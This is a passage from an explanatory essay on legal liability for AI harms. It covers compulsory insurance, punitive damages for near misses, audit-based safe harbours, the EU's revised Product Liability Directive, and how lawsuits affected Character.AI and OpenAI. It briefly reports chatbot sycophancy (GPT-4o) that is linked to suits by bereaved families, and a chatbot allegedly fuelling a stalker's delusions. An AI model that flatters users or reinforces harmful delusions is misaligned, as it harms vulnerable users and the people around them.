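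Legislators could deal with the limit on assets through **compulsory insurance**. US nuclear plants must already carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents. An insurer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. However, insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on, and one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. If insurers charged careful and careless firms the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive for care.

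Courts could also multiply the damages. When $q$ is 0.4, damages of 2.5 times the harm restore the incentive, since $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$. This fails if the firm can't pay even the original sum. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic.

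If courts always held the firm with $100 million in assets liable, it would still be unable to pay $900 million of a possible $1 billion harm. If 20 near misses occur for every catastrophe, a court could add $45 million to the damages for each near miss. At a 10 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the firm would expect two near misses a year, which would cost it $90 million in added damages. The safeguard would reduce that to $18 million. The $72 million saving, plus the $8 million the firm already had reason to save, equals the safeguard's $80 million benefit to society.

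The calculation requires a court to know that there are 20 near misses per catastrophe, and nobody knows the ratio for AI. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages. Punitive damages of $45 million would therefore usually require at least $5 million in compensatory damages. A near miss that harms nobody gives no one grounds to sue, and the prospect of a huge penalty would make companies even less willing to report one.

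A **safe harbour** would instead protect companies that pass an independent audit. Early versions of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This could persuade companies to accept audits, but it lowers $q$ for every harm the auditor overlooked. An auditor in April 2025 might have approved GPT-4o without testing for sycophancy, and the certificate would then have made it even harder for bereaved families to win in court. A fairer version would protect a company only against claims about risks that the audit examined, and only if the company hadn't withheld evidence.

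### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is making claims over software easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It classifies software, including AI, as a product, while US courts are still debating whether software is one. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, including some that appear after release through an update or the system's own learning.

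The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but gets some help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
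- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely.

These rules address the low $q$ in Shavell's formula fairly directly. They also matter for disclosure in much of Europe, where courts have usually given claimants less access to an opponent's records than US courts do. But judges must protect trade secrets, and companies can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might be important for unexpected behaviour in a new model.

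Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, which excludes most harm from biased hiring software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in cases based on fault, including some over these kinds of harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People with such claims must rely on national laws, which vary.

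### Whether the suits have changed chatbots

Character.AI made the biggest change. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, it announced it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce age checks. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children, so the lawsuits' influence is hard to isolate. Nolan reports that some of the families' own lawyers worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on the app.

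OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after the Raines sued. That is too little time to design such a feature from scratch, so the suit may have sped up an existing plan. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the coordinated cases were pending, but newer models had replaced it as the default six months earlier, so OpenAI would probably have retired it eventually without the lawsuits.

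The threat of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, despite the model's worse results on self-harm tests. Because OpenAI published those results, any family suing over the model could cite them as evidence that the company knew of a risk.

A court can change how a company treats a user much sooner if someone asks for an order instead of compensation. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Four days after she sued, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May and to provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could ask for this order because she knew about the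 danger in time to act.
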